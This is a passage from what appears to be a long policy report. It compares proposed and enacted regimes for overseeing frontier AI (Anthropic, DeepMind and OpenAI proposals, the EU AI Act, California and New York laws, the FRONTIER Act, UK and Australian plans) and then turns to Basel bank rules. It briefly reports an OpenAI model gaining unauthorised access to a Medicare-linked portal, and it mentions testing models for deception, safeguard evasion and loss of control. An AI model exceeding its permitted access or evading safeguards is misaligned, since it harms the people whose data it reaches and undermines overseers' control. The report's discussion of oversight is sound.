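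They would already give officials one power, to define "frontier model". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. That figure leaves out the earlier research, but the law would still have missed the model. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than legislators, who would have needed to pass a new bill.

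Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had a definition that officials could update. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them. Flexibility had a real drawback for these companies, because a number that officials can change quickly gives them less assurance.

Winter and Bullock accept that agencies answer less directly to voters than legislatures do. They would limit what an agency may decide and keep it responsive to Congress and the White House. But responsiveness to the White House can also make an agency unstable. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that evaluates models, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because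 he once worked for Anthropic. An office whose leaders change that often would find it hard to learn from its earlier decisions.

### Amodei's federal agency

The heads of three leading AI companies published plans for outside oversight in June and July 2026. All three say that someone other than the developer should test the most capable models before release, but they disagree about who should run the testing and how much power the tester should have.

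In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares frontier models to aircraft and uses the Federal Aviation Administration as his example of a regulator. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify requiring tests by a qualified third party and letting the government block or reverse releases.

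According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wants an agency that, from its first day, can block a release. Anthropic's more detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (2026), is milder. In it, Anthropic offers legislators several ways to block or deter a dangerous release and accepts that they could start with a lighter one.

The framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would see the full version and publish a review.

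The agency could step in if a developer failed to produce these documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also step in if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. In either case, it could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

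Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model could shut down hospital networks. Under one of Anthropic's options, the agency orders the company to stop, and the company can challenge the order in court. Under another, the agency has to file a lawsuit, perhaps with a temporary order that lapses unless a judge upholds it. Now suppose the evaluator thinks the model is safe enough but the agency's own experts disagree. One of the possible safeguards Anthropic lists would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If Congress adopted that rule, the evaluator would in effect make the decision.

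The agency's power to revise is more modest. Anthropic wants it to review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and suggests that it could also keep guidance up to date. Most other duties would presumably be in the statute. ARI's plan gives its regulator a stronger power to revise, because the regulator would set the safety standards itself. It could also intervene against an imminent threat that those standards didn't address, subject to prompt court review.

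### FINRA and Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to make and enforce rules for its own members. It writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves most changes to its rules. FINRA is private, but much of its power comes from a federal law that requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join, so expulsion can end a firm's business.

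FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Critics still think FINRA is too gentle. It gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but didn't label any in the first year. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, but leaving a new power unused for a year does suggest some reluctance.

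In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body on this pattern in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would provide most of the money, since large-scale testing needs expensive computers and expert staff. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify.

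The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The review would include tests for cyber and biological dangers and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the process proved effective, these models would have to pass before release in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

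Hassabis wants the body to update its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and drop those that models have outgrown. Automatic triggers written into a statute could end up relying on outdated tests, and regular updates would avoid that. Companies would help write the tests at first. Later the body would build its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

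The move from voluntary to mandatory review is the least developed part of Hassabis's proposal. He doesn't explain who would decide that the process works or what evidence they would need. A company that wanted review to stay voluntary could keep finding faults in the tests, and in a young field some of them would be real. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic case but wanted a clear and precise plan for making the system mandatory.

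The voluntary stage would also add little to what the government already does. By September 2026 the Trump administration had a voluntary process that could give officials up to 30 days with a model before release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI put its Astra model through this process. The standards body would mainly add regular revision, a technical staff supported by industry money, and the prospect of compulsory tests.

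FINRA is an imperfect guide to how such a body would behave. It oversees thousands of firms and can expel one without much effect on the market, while a frontier AI body would have only a handful of members, each important to its budget. The Council on Foreign Relations experts point out that FINRA's inspections have never produced information that was a national security asset. A body with early access to every company's best model would be a prime target for spies. They also note that a developer may change a model after it passes, so a single certificate could soon describe a system that no longer exists.

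### Altman's international forum

In a July 2026 article for the *Financial Times*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a US-led international forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would set accepted standards and analyse what models can do and how dangerous they are (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology.

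Altman's examples include aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites under agreements with national governments and can report serious violations to the UN Security Council, but it can't shut down a reactor itself. Altman's forum would have a different kind of leverage, since losing access to the best models could hurt a country or company. That threat would work best against those that depend on American models. It would be much weaker against developers that can build their own, and those developers' releases matter most.

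Speed is another difficulty. Altman said at a summit in February 2026 that an international body for AI would need to respond quickly as circumstances changed, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Few international organisations respond quickly, because their members have to agree first.

An international body would probably also need national regulators to carry out its decisions. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an arrangement where each country has its own rules, such as approval before release, and an international agency harmonises and monitors them. OpenAI's plan for the American part, published in June 2026, would require CAISI to evaluate models but wouldn't let it block their release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most of what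 the plan needs, including threshold definitions and assessors, does not yet exist. Under the two plans together, a developer could fail an American evaluation, release the model anyway, and face consequences only if the forum's members agreed to impose them.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis's idea made quick progress at first. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies endorsed it, and Altman called it thoughtful. By 20 July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with help from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the SEC would supervise the new body as it supervises FINRA.

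The federal part then failed when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The industry was also divided. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead on their own. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two days earlier, the head of the Canadian company Cohere had accused the leading American AI companies of forming a "cartel". On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to operate without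 government oversight.

The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the approval of outside auditors. In late September the companies were considering candidates for chief executive and hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not said publicly what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

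The companies describe FINRA as their model, but without federal oversight the Authority would lack the features that give FINRA its strength. No law would require developers to join, so a company that disliked a decision might leave. The Authority could set rules without a public agency's approval, and no agency could order it to change them. It could still be useful, since three rivals reporting incidents in the same format would produce evidence that a later regulator could use. But it could stop a dangerous release only if the company planning the release agreed to comply.

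### Competing private bodies

Some people who distrust a central regulator would prefer several private ones. In one version, a statute would let developers opt into oversight by a government-authorised private body. The body would check that the developer met a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. The government could authorise any number of these bodies, and they would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act are a similar idea.

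The best argument for this system is that nobody yet knows how to assess a frontier model well. A single regulator has to choose one method, and if it chooses badly, every developer follows a bad method. Several bodies could try different methods, and a developer could leave a body that was slow or out of date without waiting for Congress or an agency to act.

But developers may choose the body with the weakest requirements. The government could refuse to authorise lax bodies, but it would need enough expertise to recognise them, and this approach was attractive partly because it avoided the need for a large expert agency. Competition also favours qualities that developers can observe. A developer knows within weeks whether its assessor is cheap and quick, but because catastrophes are rare, it may take decades to learn which assessor is best at preventing them.

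Anthropic calls the problem "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government agencies rate the evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. That would remove much of the evaluators' incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition between them.

Anthropic disagrees even more directly about lawsuits, arguing that following federal rules should not by itself give a company immunity or a safe harbour. The promise of legal protection would persuade developers to join a voluntary private system, so removing it might leave the system with few members. But with that protection in place, a hospital harmed by a criminal's use of a model might have no claim against the developer, even if the private body had checked the model badly.

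### The forms side by side

The table includes FINRA for comparison. Funding is the point on which several of the AI plans are vaguest.

| Form | Funding | Membership | Power to revise | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, for brokerage firms | Member firms | Board with more public than industry members | Writes its own rules, mostly with SEC approval | Can suspend or expel a firm |
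| Amodei's federal agency | Open; evaluators might get government or pooled industry money | Public officials, relying on outside evaluators | Reviews at least yearly which developers are covered, and may update guidance | Yes, for listed violations, possibly only through a court |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Board including independent experts and open-source representatives | Updates tests regularly, perhaps every quarter | None at first; later, a model would have to pass before US release |
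| Altman's international forum | Open | Governments, independent experts and others | Sets international standards | Indirect, by withholding access to technology |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | Founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Sets standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Not announced |
| Competing private bodies | Probably fees from developers | Private organisations that the government authorises | Each body changes its own standards | None; a developer outside the system loses legal protection but can still release |

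## What AI laws and bills fix, and what they let officials revise

The main frontier AI laws usually fix broad duties in the statute and give officials some power to revise which companies must obey them. They leave much of the detail to the companies. For example, none of these laws lists the tests a developer must run for dangerous cyber ability. In California and the EU, the developer chooses its own tests, and under the main US bill a private assessor would choose some too. The laws differ in who can object to a poor choice and what happens after an objection.

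### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These are models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the European market. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can change those duties, and the European Commission has to propose the change first.

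The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change this number through a delegated act, the EU's version of a delegated rule. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the new text. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the new number becomes law. The EU treaties allow legislators to delegate only "non-essential" matters in this way, which helps explain why the Commission can move the threshold but not rewrite the duties.

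The Commission can also designate a single model as having systemic risk, even if it falls below the threshold. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt this by sending a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. The panel is the closest thing in current AI law to a standing committee that looks for warning signs, but it can't revise a duty or designate a model itself.

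Most of the detail is in the code of practice finalised in 2025. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while others must show this in some other adequate way. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer then picks its own cyber tests and describes its approach in a safety framework. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can question whether the tests are good enough. It is also supposed to encourage updates to the code "as appropriate", but the Act sets no deadline for them.

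In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes mostly concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and do not change the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start once it decided that the supporting technical standards were ready, or on a final date at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose to fix the dates rather than leave them to the Commission's discretion. The duties start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. Fixed dates help companies plan, but they prevent the Commission from starting the duties sooner.

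### California and New York

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have created a standing Board of Frontier Models with nine members. The governor would have appointed five of them, including one from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, and each house of the legislature would have chosen two. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the bill's compute threshold every year with the board's approval. The board would also have approved the agency's rules for auditors.

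Neither the board nor the agency could have lowered the bill's $100 million cost threshold, which a model also had to exceed to be covered. A cheap model like DeepSeek's would therefore have been exempt however low the board set the compute threshold.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and creates no board. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

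SB 53 requires a company to have a framework but lets the company revise much of what the framework requires. The framework defines the cyber test, and the attorney general can sue if the company skips the test. If the company decides that the test is too demanding, it can rewrite the framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

California officials have less freedom to revise the law. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and send recommendations to the legislature, which can ignore them. The review has to consider new evidence, federal and international thresholds, and whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it. The state's Office of Emergency Services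 has a narrower power, but one with legal effect, to accept a federal incident-reporting scheme as a substitute for California's own.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to implement SB 53, defends this light approach as a way to gather evidence for later rules. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and lets public bodies check their claims. Officials must still decide how detailed a framework should be and which incident reports need attention first, and the study predicts that these early choices will shape California's approach for years. Officials can therefore change a law's effect considerably through how they apply it, even if they have little formal power to revise it.

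New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties and thresholds are close to California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office, which can make rules to carry out the law. New York officials will therefore be able to adjust reporting details without a new statute, something California officials mostly can't do. The office isn't a deliberative committee and has no power to approve models before release.

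### The FRONTIER Act

The federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026) largely resembles SB 53 but would let officials revise considerably more. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and divides developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
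|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any amount | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety practices are adequate |

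The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the framework and the company's other safety practices are good enough. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit and still get a bad report from its verifier.

A verifier must report at least every six months, and sooner if new information makes its last report unreliable. Suppose it reports on 1 March that a company's protections against cyber misuse are too weak. The company and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, receive the report at the same time. The company has until 15 March to tell the verifier what it will do. The verifier then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March, the company must send the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish the original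 report, with sensitive parts removed.

The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for failing to respond, but it sets no direct fine for responding and rejecting the advice. Instead, it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when a company must make a correction, and much of the verifiers' power would depend on those rules.

The statute itself would define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It would also fix the standard that verifiers apply, which is that a company's safeguards must be good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, which set a ceiling on risk, this standard would let a verifier approve a fairly dangerous model if it expected the benefits to be enormous.

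The Under Secretary would set the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. These requirements, and the rules for licensing verifiers, would go through the usual process of a published draft and public comments. Verifiers could change their own methods faster, for example by replacing an outdated cyber test without waiting for Congress or a new federal rule. To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its proposed tests and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

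This arrangement still depends on officials noticing that a test is obsolete. The bill provides for expert panels on particular risks, but they would only advise on granting and revoking licences. It doesn't create a permanent committee to compare the results from all the verifiers and decide which methods work best. The Under Secretary could do this informally, but the bill doesn't require it.

### The power to suspend a model

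The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The order would last at most 45 days. Within the first ten days, the company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. Courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, although they could still hear constitutional claims.

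A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at the time. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

These expiry dates work like small sunset clauses, so a company could wait out an order if the Secretary lost interest. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to hold back a Mythos-class model on those grounds could no longer improvise as they did in 2026.

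### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026), they introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day. LegiScan listed no further action by early September. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill approved by a committee had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

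The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. King, who works on AI policy at FAI, describes this as a limit on new state rules. But a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, names the existing state laws SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. If courts accept the sponsors' reading, most of the state arrangements for reviewing and updating these duties would stop mattering. The Carnegie study expresses hope that California's experience will inform federal policy, but this clause could end much of the experiment before it has produced many results.

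King supports the bill but finds a gap in its definition of a very large developer. A company must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research company could spend $20 billion on AI, earn nothing and never need a verifier. He would cover companies that exceed either threshold. The Under Secretary couldn't make this change, because the bill allows officials to raise the dollar amounts but not to replace "and" with "or".

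### How a compute threshold ages

Training compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is only a rough measure of danger, and the compute needed to reach a given ability falls as researchers find more efficient ways to train models.

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will take

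C(t) = 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/h)

calculations after *t* months. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the halving time for language models was about eight months. After two years, the compute would have halved three times, to 1.25 × 10²⁵. A new model could then have the same dangerous ability as today's model while using only an eighth of the compute that the FRONTIER Act requires for coverage.

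Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, and its later work, from late 2025, suggested faster progress than the central figure.

| Halving time | Compute needed after two years | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 30% |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 12.5% |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6% |

The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would last longer. The compute needed for the same ability would fall below it after about 27 months if that compute halves every eight months, or in less than 17 months if it halves every five.

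The leading companies might stay above these thresholds because they usually use efficiency gains to make better models. The models most likely to fall below them come from smaller or later developers and reproduce an ability the leaders had a year or two before. This matters less if the world has already adapted to that ability, for instance by fixing the software flaws that earlier models could exploit. It matters a lot for help with biological weapons, which may be as dangerous in two years as it is now.

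The opposite problem is a threshold that comes to cover too many models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold. He or she would have to review it at least every two years, publish the decision, and give companies at least 180 days before a change took effect.

But the Under Secretary couldn't lower the compute threshold. This is odd, because the bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the best reason to lower it. Perhaps the sponsors wanted to reassure small companies, as California's legislators probably did with SB 1047's cost threshold. King would let the threshold move in either direction, and would also cover models that score highly on tests the Commerce Department chooses for dangerous abilities.

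The missing power would also limit the Secretary's emergency orders, which could generally reach only frontier models. They would usually not cover a dangerous model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, unless it was derived from a model already under an order. Otherwise, officials would have to find another legal power or improvise again. The EU's approach handles this case better, because the Commission can lower its threshold or designate the one model that worries it.

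### Plans in Britain and Australia

Britain has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only if the companies cooperate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute isn't a regulator. Companies don't have to give it new models, tell it about incidents or act when it judges a model riskier than they do.

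The committee, a cross-party group in the House of Commons, published its report on 18 November. The report recommends ways to fill ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to models or halt their deployment. Its proposals include a general statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

The committee wants more flexible regulation, but it also wants the government, answering to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept. Parliament could achieve both by passing the general duty and letting a regulator fill in the technical detail. Coordination would be difficult because many British regulators already deal with some part of AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates them.

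The government has not committed to a new regulator. In a September letter to the Commons committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Those principles could help countries write compatible laws, but in the meantime the institute would still depend on voluntary access.

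Australia has gone further. In June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator to enforce new safety duties on frontier AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. They would also have to assess risks and disclose their safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

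The Associated Press's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that legislation would set the standards, which would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. This suggests fixed duties enforced by a regulator, though the bill could give the regulator power over the details. The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Unlike a compute threshold, that definition wouldn't go out of date, but someone would have to decide each year which models it covered. When the government announced the plan, it had not set a date for introducing the bill.

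### Who can change what

| Law or proposal | Fixed by the legislature | Open to revision, and by whom | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Duties to evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents and keep models secure | The Commission can move the 10²⁵ threshold either way and designate single models; the AI Office encourages updates to the code | When needed |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Main duties and the $100 million cost threshold | A state agency would have set the compute threshold, with the board's approval | Every year from 2027 |
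| California SB 53, in force | Main duties and the thresholds for models and developers | The Department of Technology recommends new definitions; companies revise their own frameworks | Every year |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Main duties and thresholds | An office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the law | When the office sees a need |
| US FRONTIER Act, before Congress | Duties of each tier, definition of a catastrophe, emergency procedure | The Under Secretary sets framework and licensing rules and can raise thresholds; verifiers update their tests | Framework rules reviewed every year, thresholds at least every two years |
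| UK committee's proposals | Would include a general duty to prevent harm | The government would decide how much risk is acceptable | Open |
| Australian government's plan | Safety and security duties | Not announced | Not announced |

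## How the Basel Committee writes and revises bank rules

A bank mostly lends other people's money. Suppose it makes $100 billion of loans, using $92 billion from depositors and $8 billion from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5 billion, the shareholders lose most of their stake, but the bank can still pay every depositor. If borrowers fail to repay $10 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the bank is $2 billion short. Shareholders keep the profits in good years and can't lose more than they put in, so they may prefer to put in less than depositors and taxpayers would like. Governments therefore set a minimum for how much of a bank's funding must come from shareholders.

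The Basel minimum is a ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

If a bank has $100 billion of loans with a risk weight of 100%, its risk-weighted assets are also $100 billion, and an 8% minimum requires $8 billion of capital. Lower weights reduce the required capital, as they did at large international banks between 1993 and 2011.

### Basel I, II and III

Basel I (1988) set a common minimum capital ratio of 8%, which large international banks had to meet by the end of 1992. According to the Basel Committee's own history, supervisors had seen banks' capital ratios fall while the Latin American debt crisis made lending riskier. The accord at first covered only credit risk, the danger that borrowers don't repay. A 1996 amendment added market risk, the danger of losses when the prices of currencies, shares or commodities change.

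Basel II (2004) tied capital requirements more closely to the risk of each loan and let banks use their own risk models more widely. It also required capital against operational risk, such as fraud or a failed computer system. The Committee called these requirements the first of three "pillars". Under the second, supervisors review how each bank judges its own need for capital. Under the third, banks publish information about their risks so that investors can put pressure on careless banks.

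Basel III (2010, completed in 2017) required more and better capital, with a larger share from ordinary shareholders. It added a buffer above the minimum, and a bank that uses it must limit payouts such as dividends. A second buffer applies during credit booms. Banks must also meet a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, and hold enough cash to survive 30 days of stress. The most important banks need extra capital. The 2017 revisions limited how far internal models can reduce a bank's capital requirement.

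### Who sits on the Committee

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries, created the Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted currency markets. It now has 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions that hold 90% of the world's banking assets, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*. Banks and parliaments have no seats on the Committee.

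Under its charter, the Basel Committee generally meets three times a year. Each member institution sends a senior official with the authority to commit it. The officials decide by consensus, so a determined member can hold up a standard. For major decisions, the Committee also seeks the endorsement of the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, which consists of the heads of the member institutions. This group appoints the Committee's chair for a three-year term, renewable once.

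The Basel Committee does most of its work between meetings. Its *Organisation and governance* page lists standing groups for risk assessment, supervision, standard-setting and outreach. Working groups of experts from the member institutions do the technical work, and the Committee can create a temporary task force for an urgent problem. The secretariat, at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, consists mainly of people on loan from members, so many of those who help prepare a standard will return to an authority that has to apply it.

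### One standard from start to finish

The Committee's limit on large exposures shows the whole procedure. An exposure is what a bank could lose if a borrower or trading partner, called a counterparty, failed. The Financial Stability Institute's *The treatment of large exposures in the Basel capital standards* (2018) explains that even a bank with a strong capital ratio may fail if one large counterparty collapses. The ratio doesn't account for this risk because its formula assumes a bank has countless tiny loans. If the bank with $8 billion of capital had lent $10 billion to one company, that company's collapse could ruin the bank.

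In 1991 the Committee advised supervisors to cap a bank's exposure to any one counterparty at 25% of its capital, but it didn't explain how to measure an exposure. The 2008 crisis showed that banks often failed to add up what one counterparty owed to their different departments. When the insurer AIG ran into trouble that September, officials feared that several very large banks were relying on it for protection against losses. The Committee then compared its members' rules and found limits ranging from 10% to 50% of capital.

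The Basel Committee's draft *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* (March 2013) kept the limit on exposure to a single counterparty at 25% of capital but defined capital more narrowly, which made the limit tighter. A bank with $8 billion of such capital could have at most $2 billion at risk with one counterparty. Banks would also report every exposure above 5% of capital, so that supervisors had warning well before a bank reached the limit.

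The charter requires public consultation on standards, normally for 90 days, or 45 for technical amendments. The Basel Committee published 51 comment letters on its draft large exposures framework, most of them from banks, other financial firms and their associations. Four came from supervisors in Denmark, Norway, Poland and Dubai, none of which had a seat on the Committee. One of the longest letters, *Supervisory Framework for Measuring and Controlling Large Exposures* (2013), came from The Clearing House, an American banking association, and five other industry groups. They supported an international limit but thought the draft greatly overstated many exposures.

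The Committee had also promised an impact study before settling on the limit, in which banks would use their own data to calculate how the draft would affect them. It already ran similar exercises for Basel III as a whole, including one with 227 banks described in its *Results of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2013* (2014). For large exposures, the Committee's early figures suggested that few banks would break the limit, but the data were incomplete and came from countries with different rules.

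The Clearing House (2013) produced a much more alarming estimate, that the exposures of seven large American banks would exceed the proposed limits by a total of $732 billion. This assumed a 10% limit on exposures between the world's most important banks. The Committee eventually chose 15%, so the estimate overstates the effect of the final standard. The banks had both the data and a reason to emphasise the cost, which is why a regulator needs its own impact study.

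The Committee announced the result in its *Final standard for measuring and controlling large exposures* (2014). In the table, "Tier 1" is capital that absorbs losses while a bank keeps operating, and derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate.

| Issue | Draft, March 2013 | What the industry groups wanted | Final standard, April 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
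| Capital behind the 25% limit | Tier 1, or a narrower part of it | Total regulatory capital plus reserves for bad loans | Tier 1 |
| Measuring derivatives | A standard formula | Banks' internal models | A standard formula |
| Exposures between the most important banks | A tighter limit | No tighter limit, at least until further study | 15% |
| Insurance against a borrower's default | Count the insurer as the counterparty | Treat the insurance like other derivatives | Different treatment for a limited range of contracts |

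The Committee also raised the reporting threshold from 5% to 10%, which reduced banks' paperwork but gave supervisors less warning. It exempted certain clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, and promised to review that exemption by 2016. Industry groups had argued that a limit would discourage banks from using clearing houses just when governments wanted them to. The groups won some useful concessions but did not get the changes they wanted on internal models or the definition of capital.

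Some vague wording also became more exact. A bank must treat two companies as one counterparty if trouble at one would probably spread to the other. In the draft, one sign of this was that one company earned a "substantial part" of its income from the other. The Basel Committee's current standard, *Large exposures*, replaces that phrase with "50% or more".

### From Basel into national law

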